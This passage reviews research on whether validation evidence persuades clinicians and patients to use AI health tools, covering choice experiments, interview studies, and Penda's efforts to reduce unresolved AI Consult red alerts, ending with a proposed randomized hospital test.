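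The clinicians clearly preferred a product supported by a randomised trial to one supported only by observational data. Adding observational data to a trial did not make a product more appealing to them. On Hendrix's preference scale, having a trial instead of observational data was worth 1.24 points. Reducing missed cancers from 15% to 11% was worth 1.46 points, and reducing them to 6% was worth 2.68.

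These figures don't establish that evidence matters less than accuracy, because the comparison was artificial. The clinicians knew exactly how many cancers each imaginary product missed, whatever studies supported it. In practice, they would need the studies to find that out. They were also a small group, most of whom joined through other participants, and they answered before today's chatbots existed.

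*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 choice experiments with patients, clinicians and the public. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 situations the experiments covered, but not in any of the three experiments that asked clinicians about decision support. In Ghana, 362 clinicians gave the most weight to how they would interact with the tool and the least to effectiveness. In Germany, 114 physicians gave the most weight to saving time. In the Netherlands, 109 trauma surgeons gave the most weight to how the tool presented information, although that experiment did not include effectiveness as a feature.

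These results may depend on the options in each experiment. For example, if two products are 99% and 97% accurate but one takes an hour longer, time will look more important than accuracy. Still, the results suggest that better evidence of accuracy may not persuade clinicians to use a slow or awkward tool.

All 28 experiments used hypothetical choices, and none compared the answers with what people later did. Some evidence comes from clinicians who had used a real tool. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, an interview study about AI that sorts chest X-rays, one doctor had attended a briefing on the tool's high sensitivity and said it gave her "mental reassurance" when the tool reported a normal result. Another wanted to know its sensitivity, its specificity and the reference standard before trusting it. But in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental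 Health Model*, clinicians showed trust in a model before seeing any data on its validity, though they would use it in future only if such data supported it.

In at least one experiment, patients responded to performance data. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* reports that the odds of intending to use an AI device were 59% higher when its description listed high rather than low performance, and 73% higher when it mentioned regulatory approval. Clinicians might react differently because they know more about such figures and are accountable for the result.

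No published study seems to have measured how much clinicians used a tool before and after they saw its validation data. The closest evidence comes from the first month of Penda's earlier study, when clinicians who could see AI Consult's red alerts left the problem unresolved almost as often as clinicians whose alerts stayed hidden in shadow mode. Penda's reviewers had found the alerts generally good, so poor advice was not the main reason for the small difference.

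Penda's clinical leaders then began presenting real cases in which a red alert had led to better care, and respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others. Each clinician also learned how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers, and many were surprised. Afterward, the share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell substantially among clinicians who had the tool.

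Penda made these changes together, so it is impossible to tell which of them worked. They suggest that colleagues have more influence than the 16% in the Wolters Kluwer survey implies, and that examples from a clinician's own workplace may be more persuasive than a published error rate. But clinicians who learn that their employer is counting unresolved alerts may start to follow bad advice, and Korom and colleagues did not report whether that happened.

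A hospital could test the effect of evidence by showing a random half of its staff how often a tool they already have is right and wrong on local patients, broken down by type of case, and then comparing the two halves' usage logs and decisions. To count as helpful, the evidence should lead staff to accept more of the tool's correct advice and reject more of its mistakes, as well as use it more often.
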